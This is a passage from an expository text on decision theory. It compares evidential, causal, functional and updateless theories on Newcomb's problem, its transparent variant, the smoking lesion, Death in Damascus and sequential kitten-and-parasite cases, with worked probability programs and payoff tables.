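A modeller can give the copies a common source instead of forcing them to agree afterwards. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) starts from two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. If someone knows only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and thinks each equally likely, she can inspect both machines completely and still not know what either will display. But she should be sure that they will display the same number. In an ordinary causal graph, full knowledge of the two machines would make the displays independent, so she would give a mismatch a probability of 1/2. Yudkowsky therefore adds an unobserved node for the output of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. The node represents uncertainty about mathematics, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, and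 he doesn't claim that such outputs exist as objects.

He then treats a decision as the output of a computation. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Andy is a person running on a computer. The predictor copies him at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the experiment, and fills the closed box if the copy one-boxes. The real Andy chooses at 8 a.m. A node for the output of Andy's decision process has arrows to both the copy's choice and his own. A timeless agent scores each possible value of that node, and each value determines both choices, so the agent one-boxes.

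Yudkowsky objects that a causal agent uses two graphs. After watching a thousand correct predictions, it can infer from another player's choice what is in that player's box. When its own turn comes, it treats its choice as independent of its causes, and so imagines a world in which one computation gives two answers. A timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, since its computation has only one real output, but it doesn't yet know which are impossible.

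When the predictor sometimes errs, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the decision node to the forecast, with a probability of error. He calls his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc", because Bayes nets aren't well suited to uncertainty about mathematics. This graph matches the disposition program above if the disposition is the output of the agent's procedure. Setting that output to "one-box" gives $8, and setting it to "two-box" gives $3.

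One program therefore covers all three rules:

| Operation on the disposition program | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the choice | $8 | $3 |
| Set the choice | $5 | $6 |
| Set the disposition | $8 | $3 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops the idea into functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure, considering the effects of that output everywhere the procedure is computed or predicted. Two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it, and FDT uses this dependence where CDT uses causal dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends the same theory.

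FDT and EDT agree in Newcomb's problem but disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky's variant, a gene causes throat abscesses and makes people chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. In his diagram, the gene determines which decision procedure a person runs but not what that procedure outputs. Setting the output to "chew" therefore does not change the probability of the gene, and chewing is better whatever that probability is.

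Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by asking whether a causal agent would accept a binding commitment in each problem. Before the predictor acts, the agent would commit to one-boxing, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't remove the lesion. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards, though this doesn't refute the usual causal argument for two-boxing once the boxes are in place.

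### Which nodes belong to the same procedure?

An FDT agent can't tell from the disposition program where that difference lies. The program becomes a lesion problem if we rename the disposition as a gene, a forecast of two-boxing as cancer, and two-boxing as smoking. All carriers smoke and nobody else does, and 80% of carriers and 20% of other people get cancer. If smoking is worth $1 and staying healthy $10, the probabilities, payoffs and causal arrows are all the same as before.

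FDT should one-box in the original problem and smoke in the renamed version. These are opposite choices in the same program, so no calculation that uses only the program can produce both. CDT needed causal arrows in addition to probabilities, and FDT also needs a label marking which nodes are outputs of the agent's own procedure.

A defender would seem right to say that the renamed program is a bad model of the lesion problem, since the gene and the procedure's output should be separate nodes, as in the gum diagram. But the modeller has to know that they should be separate before drawing the graph, and cannot detect a mistake from the probabilities.

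Under Yudkowsky's partial test, two computations can share a node if they provably return the same answer. A predictor can pass without copying every neuron, just as a schoolchild can sum the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. Most predictors would still fail. If the predictor simulates Andy in a room with blue walls and the real room is green, the simulated and real Andy will probably make the same choice, but nobody can prove it. And if tiny disturbances make 70% of the simulated Andys choose one way and 30% the other, it is unclear how far they run the same procedure.

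FDT also has to say what would follow if a fixed function had a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 678 × 987 were 669168. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They consider a variant in which the agent imagines using a different function, but the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine that function having a different output. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also concedes that FDT has "new conceptual problems of its own".

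Choosing a node is a difficulty for CDT as well as FDT. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), CDT by graph surgery requires a graph in which the agent's action is a single node, and it isn't clear that this identifies the best action. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes EDT, CDT and FDT using causal graphs with an explicit variable for the agent's decision rule. Such a variable gives the missing label a place in the model, but the modeller still has to decide what depends on it.

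### Spohn's causal case for one-boxing

A causal theorist can reach one-boxing without intervening on mathematics. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to find it self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. His argument for one-boxing, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), separates an action from the decision that causes it. The decision is a mental state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention, and it can exist well before the action. A "reflexive" model is a causal graph that includes this state as a node.

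Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention. By noon the scan is over, so drinking seems pointless, and someone who foresees this can't sincerely intend to drink. Spohn replies that the scientist is asking for a decision before midnight. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and its effects are good overall. A rational person therefore decides to drink, and at noon drinks without reconsidering.

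When Ellery Eells applied the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem, he assumed that some unknown factor causes both the forecast and the agent's decision. Spohn instead makes the decision the common cause of the forecast and the agent's action. If deciding to one-box causes the predictor to fill the box, CDT recommends deciding to one-box.

He also shows how to remove the decision node and return to an ordinary model. Removing a common cause leaves a correlation between its effects, which he represents with an arrow from the action to the forecast, even though the forecast came first. He calls this a "shadow arrow" because it reflects a hidden common cause and involves no backward causation. Reducing the disposition program this way gives the program that samples the choice first and then the forecast from a table of hit rates. Surgery on that program gives $8 and $3.

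Spohn's version of CDT still recommends smoking if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. It recommends abstaining if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, because the decision then has a harmful side effect. All the arrows in his reflexive models are ordinary causal ones, so his argument requires the decision to exist early enough to influence the predictor. FDT has no such requirement, and would let an agent's choice make a difference to a calculation on the far side of the universe.

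This requirement is awkward in Newcomb's problem, where people usually hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have firm beliefs about questions they have never considered. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. This objection is strong against the claim that everyone is already committed. Spohn's model fits if the agent's commitment existed earlier and the predictor detected it, but an agent that is still undecided can't assume that this happened.

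### Decision theory as structural equations

The models so far score actions or outputs. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) also scores the theories themselves, and argues that claims that one theory outperforms another mean little without a definition of performance. He builds on structural equation models, a standard tool in statistics, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random term independent of the others. An agent is one complete setting of these random terms, and a population is a distribution over settings. He adds two variables to record which decision theory the agent follows and what it believes about the population.

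This lets Sjölander separate an agent's beliefs from the facts. An EDT agent chooses the act that it believes has the highest average utility among people who perform it. A CDT agent chooses the act that it believes would have the highest average utility if everyone were made to perform it. Sjölander adds "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises its own utility under intervention instead of a population average.

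His measure of performance is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone follow a given theory, perhaps through education. He assumes that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. From these assumptions he proves that:

- all EDT agents choose the same act, as do all CDT agents;
- CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT;
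- personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory.

Suppose 60% of people would get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the other 40% would get the reverse. Under CDT everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory everyone picks the act that suits them and the average is 1. It isn't surprising that agents do best this way, because having "correct beliefs" here means knowing exactly how each act would turn out for them, including whether they would get cancer.

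Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory an agent follows. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, CDT does better exactly when

Δ < (value of the open box) / (value of the full closed box),

which is 0.1 at the stakes used here. Suppose that the forecast matches the act recommended by the imposed theory 80% of the time. Then Δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the averages are $8 for EDT and $3 for CDT. If the imposed theory has no effect on the forecast and half the boxes are full, Δ is 0 and the averages are $5 and $6. These are the scores from the disposition program, but they now depend on a fact about the predictor.

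EDT's test has the same threshold, because when the hit rates total more than 1.1, the probability of a two-boxing forecast is over 0.1 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. That difference is a correlation, while Δ is a causal effect, so the two can have different values. A predictor that relies on age and education might be right about most people today, yet its forecasts might not change if a school taught everyone CDT.

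Sjölander also considers theories under which agents should randomise. For example, suppose the predictor runs two independent simulations of the agent and predicts two-boxing only if both two-box. An agent that two-boxes with probability p then averages p + 10(1 − p²) dollars. The best value of p is 0.05, which gives $10.025, slightly more than the $10 from always one-boxing.

The measure won't persuade someone who thinks two-boxing is rational and one-boxing only earns more money. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of FDT, makes this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Sjölander accepts that the right measure depends on one's perspective. A policy-maker acts before the predictor does, so a causal theorist can accept Sjölander's results and still take both boxes herself.

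### What kind of predictor could exist?

Neal thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because people haven't considered the problem in concrete terms. In his version, the predictor examines ordinary people before filling the boxes. They then have ample time to think, and they care only about the money from this one game. The predictor is part of the physical world, can't see the future, and is right with the same probability R about one-boxers and two-boxers.

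He also requires that nothing the participants know changes R for either choice, including their initial inclinations and how their deliberation is going. This condition excludes the tickle defence. It also excludes the disposition program's agent when the agent knows it is disposed to one-box, because the forecast is then right with probability 0.8 if it one-boxes and 0.2 if it two-boxes. Neal allows small departures from equal accuracy, since no real predictor would meet the condition exactly.

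These conditions don't require a nearly perfect predictor. At the usual stakes, EDT favours one-boxing even if R is barely above 1/2, and Neal argues that a predictor could be this accurate today by exploiting statistical patterns. This answers Arif Ahmed, who called the problem science fiction, and José Luis Bermúdez, who challenged others to describe a realistic case in full. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational in such cases, because a forecast from statistics about people like you is clearly not affected by what you now decide.

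An evidential theorist need not agree. At the stakes used here, with a predictor of R = 0.6, one-boxing is worth $6 on average and two-boxing $5. The theorist can accept every detail of the mechanism and still choose by those averages. Neal's examples show that the problem can't be dismissed as impossible, but the case for two-boxing still rests on a causal intuition.

Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too, and the participant can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. A simulated person's choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

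Let t be the participant's probability of being the simulation, and suppose that a simulated participant wants the real one to have the money. One-boxing instead of two-boxing gains $10 if the participant is simulated and loses $1 if they are real, so CDT recommends one-boxing if 10t > 1 − t, or t > 1/11. At t = 1/2, one-boxing is better by $4.50 in expectation. Neal concludes that CDT correctly recommends taking two boxes against a statistical predictor and one box against a simulator.

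Andy's predictor is a simulator of this kind, so Neal and Yudkowsky both favour one-boxing. Yudkowsky's reason is that Andy changes the output of a computation that runs twice, while Neal's is that the participant is unsure which run they are. A model of Neal's argument therefore needs a variable for which run the agent is, like the current-day variable in the Sleeping Beauty program. The two views disagree when the other party isn't a simulation. In the prisoner's dilemma, Neal recommends defecting, whereas an FDT agent cooperates if its opponent reasons as it does.

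## Should the model condition on an action or on a whole policy?

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, so the agent sees whether the second box holds $10 before it chooses. Di Lavore and Román conclude that evidential decision theory (EDT) still recommends one-boxing, while MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it recommends two-boxing. A program for the problem can produce either answer, depending on whether it includes one particular line.

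### The line that separates the two answers

The second box is full exactly when the predictor forecast one-boxing, so an agent that sees the box also knows the forecast. With a predictor that is right 80% of the time, the program is:

```
forecast ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}
choice   ← CASE forecast OF
             one-box ↦ one-box with probability 4/5, two-box with probability 1/5
             two-box ↦ one-box with probability 1/5, two-box with probability 4/5
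payoff   ← CASE (forecast, choice) OF …
OBSERVE(forecast = one-box)
OBSERVE(choice = one-box)
RETURN(payoff)
```

The first OBSERVE line records that the agent saw a full box. Without it, the program gives the same scores as it would for opaque boxes.

| What the solver observes | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Only the choice | $8 | $3 |
| The choice and a full box | $10 | $11 |
| The choice and an empty box | $0 | $1 |

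As in Monty Hall, Di Lavore and Román's rule for EDT conditions only on the action. MacDermott and colleagues also condition on what the agent saw. The agent's choice then gives it no further evidence about the forecast, and taking the extra dollar is better whether the box is full or empty.

The $8 score is appropriate for an agent that decides before it observes anything. If the agent decides after observing, leaving the observation out of the model needs a justification, because the Monty Hall program includes an OBSERVE line for the door the player saw open.

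With the line included, an evidential agent two-boxes at any accuracy below 100%. At exactly 100%, two-boxing in front of a full box has validity 0, so EDT scores one-boxing at $10 but has no score for two-boxing to compare it with. In Di Lavore and Román's Haskell library, the division by zero would stop the program.

### Four policies for two boxes

A policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. With transparent boxes there are four policies, and two of them respond differently to a full box and an empty one. Scoring only the actions "one-box" and "two-box" doesn't evaluate those two policies. To score them, the program can sample a policy first, use it to choose the action, and condition on the policy at the end.

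The modeller also has to say what the predictor forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues have it forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, while in a simpler version it forecasts what the agent will actually do. The table gives the average payoff of each policy under both versions.

| Policy | Forecast of the response to a full box, 80% accurate | The same forecast, always right | Forecast must equal the actual choice |
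|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $8.00 | $10 | $10 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $8.20 | $10 | $5.50 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $2.20 | $0 | undefined |
| Always two-box | $3.00 | $1 | $1 |

With the 80% predictor, the best policy is to one-box if the second box is full and two-box if it is empty. This policy earns an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = $8.20, because the agent still collects the dollar when the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty.

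The last column shows why the simpler story is poor. An agent that two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty makes every forecast false, so the constraint removes all the cases. An agent that does the opposite makes either forecast true, so the constraint doesn't determine what is in the box. This second agent's score of $5.50 comes entirely from the uniform prior over forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues report that Christopher Meacham avoids the contradiction by banning policies that cause it, but they prefer to make the forecast depend on the agent's policy, which works for every policy.

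The agent one-boxes in front of a full box only if it chooses a policy and also ignores what it has seen when it scores the policies. If the program instead conditions on what the agent has seen, with the line OBSERVE(forecast = one-box), the two policies that one-box when the box is full score $10 and the other two score $11.

### Death in Damascus

Di Lavore and Román do condition on a policy in another problem, Death in Damascus. A merchant meets Death in Damascus, and Death promises to come for him the next day. The merchant can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death is a perfect predictor and will be waiting in whichever city the merchant chooses. Surviving is worth 1000, dying is worth 0, and the journey subtracts 1.

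They then let the merchant toss a coin that Death can't predict. Their program samples a strategy, and Death knows the strategy but not how the coin will land:

```
strategy ← UNIFORM{stay, flee, toss}
death    ← CASE strategy OF
             stay ↦ Damascus
             flee ↦ Aleppo
             toss ↦ Damascus with probability 1/2, Aleppo with probability 1/2
city     ← CASE strategy OF
             stay ↦ Damascus
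             flee ↦ Aleppo
             toss ↦ Damascus with probability 1/2, Aleppo with probability 1/2
payoff   ← CASE (city, death) OF …
OBSERVE(strategy = toss)
RETURN(payoff)
```

Observing "stay" leaves only the case where the merchant dies at home, worth 0. Observing "flee" leaves only the case where he travels and dies, worth −1. Observing "toss" leaves four equally likely cases worth 1000, 0, 999 and −1, which average 499.5. EDT therefore recommends staying if the merchant has no coin and tossing the coin if he has one.

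The program would give very different scores if it observed the city instead of the strategy. Half of all the merchants end up in Damascus. Two thirds of these chose to stay, and they die. The others tossed the coin and survive half the time, so the average score is 1/3 × 500 ≈ 166.7. The average for Aleppo is 1 less. These scores mix merchants with different strategies, so they depend on how common coin-tossers are. If the prior for tossing is τ and the other two strategies are equally likely, Damascus scores 500τ and Aleppo scores 500τ − 1. Other merchants' coin tosses shouldn't make a merchant who has decided to stay expect to survive. If the program observes the strategy, each score covers only merchants with that strategy, and the strategy's prior cancels.

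Causal decision theory (CDT) has more trouble with the version that has no coin. Let p be the merchant's probability that Death will be in Damascus. The causal scores are

EU(stay) = 1000 × (1 − p),

EU(flee) = 999 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 1000p − 1.

If the merchant expects to stay, he should be nearly certain that Death will be in Damascus. At p = 1, fleeing scores 999 and staying scores 0, so CDT recommends fleeing. But once he expects to flee, p falls to 0. Staying then scores 1000 and fleeing scores −1, so CDT recommends staying. Expecting to follow either recommendation gives him evidence that he should do the opposite.

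The scores are equal only at p = 0.5005, where both are 499.5. The merchant can hold that belief while he is undecided, but learning which city he has chosen would change it again. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this instability because two-boxing is better by $1 for every p. In Damascus, CDT needs the merchant's probability for his own choice, but EDT doesn't because it scores each action using the forecast that goes with it.

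The coin helps a causal merchant only if something binds him to follow it. Suppose the coin comes up Aleppo and he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going to Aleppo is then worth 499 and staying is worth 500, so he would rather ignore the coin and save the cost of the journey.

### Evidence from actions the agent hasn't reached yet

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents that make several choices in a row. At each step the agent acts and then perceives something, which brings it some utility. A hidden state, such as an infection, can affect both its actions and what it perceives. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next percept, and π the agent's plan for later steps. An agent can predict e in three ways:

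| Theory | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e \| h, a, π) |
| Causal | P(e \| h, do(a)) |

The agent adds the utility of e to the value of continuing from there, then averages the results. It may only follow a plan that it will still want to carry out at each later step. This stops a policy-evidential agent from making rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains, because the agent wouldn't want to do that once it rained.

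CDT has only one sequential form because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, intervening on the whole plan gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone. Intervening on a later action removes its dependence on the hidden state, so the planned actions carry no information about that state.

A variant of the smoking lesion problem separates the two evidential forms. In it, a parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. The agent can pay a doctor to remove the parasite. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. An action-evidential agent sees the doctor, but a policy-evidential agent doesn't, because it already counts its policy of not petting kittens as evidence that it is healthy.

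In this worked example, half of all people have the parasite. Of those who skip the doctor, 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people meet a kitten. Among those who meet one, 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people pet it. Being ill subtracts 10 from utility, petting a kitten adds 1, and visiting the doctor subtracts 3 and ends the scenario.

An agent that meets no kitten has a 20% chance of being infected, so its expected utility is −2. If it meets one and leaves it alone, these two pieces of evidence cancel out, so its chance of infection is 50% and its expected utility is −5. Petting the kitten would raise the chance to 94%, so both evidential agents plan to leave it alone.

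The action-evidential agent uses the ordinary probability of meeting a kitten, 1/2, so skipping the doctor scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−5) = −3.5. The policy-evidential agent first conditions on never petting a kitten. An infected person acts in line with this plan with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and a healthy person with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Conditioning on the plan therefore lowers the agent's probability of infection to 0.36 / 1.32 ≈ 0.27, and skipping the doctor scores about −2.7.

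| Theory | Skip the doctor | See the doctor | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −3.5 | −3 | See the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −2.7 | −3 | Skip the doctor |
| Causal | −4.5 | −3 | See the doctor |

The causal agent would pet the kitten, so it scores skipping the doctor at −4.5 rather than −5. The policy-evidential agent's choice looks like a more serious mistake than refusing to pet a kitten, since the agent turns down a real cure because of something it may never have the chance to do.

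The direction of the disagreement depends on who meets kittens. If everyone had an even chance of meeting one, skipping the doctor would score −3.5 for the action-evidential agent and −4 for the policy-evidential one. Someone who meets no kitten can't break a plan never to pet one, so conditioning on the plan makes meeting no kitten more likely and gives the agent less good news than conditioning on leaving a kitten alone.

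Everitt and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the closed box before it chooses. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it will take both boxes either way. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because they would two-box after seeing the contents. With the 80% predictor and a uniform forecast, both expect $8 from one-boxing without looking, but they disagree about the value of looking. The action-evidential agent gives a full box a probability of 1/2 if it looks, so it expects 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = $6 from looking and then two-boxing. The policy-evidential agent takes into account that it will two-box, so it gives a full box a probability of only 1/5 and expects $3. The policy-evidential agent's prediction is the better one, since two-boxers do average $3 against this predictor.

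In another variant, the agent can sign a contract that penalizes it for two-boxing. Suppose the contract costs $3 and the penalty is $2. (Everitt and colleagues use $300,000 and $2,000, with the usual million-dollar box.) An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it will one-box anyway. A causal agent signs only if the predictor hasn't acted yet. After signing, two-boxing would gain the agent $1 but cost it $2, so it will one-box, and a reliable predictor fills the box. The agent leaves with $10 − $3 = $7 instead of the $1 it would get without signing.

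Everitt and colleagues require every action to have positive probability in every hidden state. This excludes the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, where a full box would make two-boxing impossible.

### Adding decision rules to the graph

A policy-evidential agent conditions on its future actions but still remembers what it has seen, so it takes both boxes when it sees that the box is full. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it chooses a whole policy without conditioning on the agent's observations, and "updateful" if it chooses an action and conditions on them.

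They represent the difference in a mechanised causal graph. This is an ordinary causal graph in which each variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets the variable's probabilities given its other causes. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's decision rule. For transparent boxes, the arrows are:

```
rule      → mechanism of the forecast → forecast
rule      → choice
forecast  → choice      (the agent sees the boxes)
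forecast  → payoff
choice    → payoff
```

The rule plays the role that the disposition played in the earlier program for Newcomb's problem. The payoff also has a mechanism, but that mechanism makes no difference here.

MacDermott and colleagues define each theory by what the agent observes or sets in the graph:

- EDT maximises E(U | choice = x, observations).
- CDT maximises E(U | do(choice = x), observations).
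- Functional decision theory (FDT), which chooses the best output for the agent's decision procedure, maximises E(U | do(rule = d)).

The agent's choice is evidence about the rule, and therefore about the forecast, when the boxes are opaque. But if the boxes are transparent, the agent already knows the forecast, so the choice is evidence about the payoff only through its direct effect. An FDT agent one-boxes in both versions because setting the rule affects the forecast before the agent sees anything.

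Decision theories can be classified by whether they are updateful or updateless, and by whether they condition, intervene on physical causes, or intervene on logical ones, which gives six theories. A logical intervention on a rule changes the result of a computation wherever anyone runs it. The six theories are compared on three problems, including the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which both players run the same source code.

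| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Every updateless theory one-boxes when the boxes are transparent, so one-boxing there doesn't require FDT's unusual notion of causation. A causal agent that picks a policy also one-boxes, because its decision rule physically causes the forecast. In the twin problem, the two notions of causation give different answers. Changing one player's compiled program doesn't physically change the other's, so an updateless causal agent defects. Under FDT's notion, the intervention changes how the shared code compiles everywhere, so both players change and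 cooperating is better.

The theories also need different data. As in the smoking lesion problem, a survey is enough for EDT, while CDT needs something like a trial that assigns actions at random. In this problem, the predictor must also be unable to foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the trial would assign decision rules. FDT requires the effect of a logical intervention, which nobody knows how to measure, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a difficulty for FDT and suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary evidence and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

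### When an agent can safely wait and see

Choosing a policy in advance and choosing an action after an observation usually lead to the same behaviour. To see when they must, give each policy π its own probability distribution over complete histories, where a history records what the agent saw, did and received. Now suppose that a history has the same probability under every policy that could produce it. For a single choice made after an observation o, the expected utility of a policy is then

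EU(π) = Σ P(o) × V(o, π(o)), summing over the observations o,

where V(o, a) is the average utility of doing a after seeing o. Here P(o) doesn't depend on the policy. If two policies differ only in their response to one observation, all their other histories have the same probabilities, so the probability of that observation must be the same too. Each term of the sum contains only one of the policy's actions. The agent can therefore wait for the observation and pick the best action then, and it will end up following the best policy.

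The assumption fails when the boxes are transparent. With the 80% predictor, an agent whose policy is "always two-box" sees an empty box and takes both boxes with probability 0.8. The policy "one-box if full, two-box if empty" produces the same history with probability 0.2. What the agent would do with a full box affects how often it sees an empty one, so choosing the best action separately for a full box and an empty box doesn't give the best policy.

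The problem is worse if the predictor is perfect. An agent that always two-boxes then never sees a full box, so its experience is compatible with the policy of one-boxing if the box is full. That policy would have earned it $10 instead of $1, but the agent could play any number of times without finding this out, because the payoff depends entirely on what it would do in a situation that, for this agent, has probability zero. If the predictor sometimes fills the box for two-boxers by mistake, the agent sees full boxes, and its experience at least distinguishes the two policies.

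### Advice and design

Whether these facts count against two-boxing depends on what a decision theory is for. *coherent care* describes an advice stance and a design stance. On the advice stance, decision theory studies what advice would be best for someone facing a choice. On the design stance, it is about designing decision procedures.

An adviser starts from the agent's current beliefs and available actions. If the agent sees a full box, she should tell it to take $11 instead of $10. A designer chooses the agent's decision procedure in advance. She treats a decision problem as something that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome, possibly using the procedure more than once. Here the predictor uses it to make a forecast, and the agent uses it again to choose. Against the 80% predictor, the designer picks a procedure that one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty,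 because it averages $8.20, while always two-boxing averages $3.

The adviser's and the designer's scores don't seem to conflict, because the two are answering different questions. But an agent in front of a full box still has to take one box or two, and the adviser and the designer can disagree about which it should do.

The readings also differ on which problems are worth discussing. An adviser can consider any set of beliefs, including those of a two-boxer who sees a full box left by a perfect predictor. A designer can object that no two-boxing procedure will ever face that situation. She can object similarly to the smoking lesion problem, because causal agents would all smoke and so couldn't have produced the survey figures. An adviser can reply that real people are often wrong about themselves and still need advice.

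A drawback of the designer's approach is that an updateless agent needs the probabilities it had before it looked. Suppose that before looking, the agent gave probability w to facing a perfect predictor, and probability 1 − w to someone having tossed a fair coin to decide whether to fill the second box. It will two-box if that box is empty. If it plans to one-box when the box is full, its expected payoff is 10w + 5.5(1 − w). If it plans to two-box then too, its expected payoff is w + 6(1 − w). One-boxing when the box is full is better if w is above 1/19, or about 5%.

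The programs supply w in their opening lines, but an agent that finds itself in front of a full box may have no definite earlier opinion to use. Two updateless agents could see the same box and now hold the same beliefs about how it was filled, yet choose differently because one of them used to think such predictors were less likely. EDT and CDT use only the agent's current beliefs and options.
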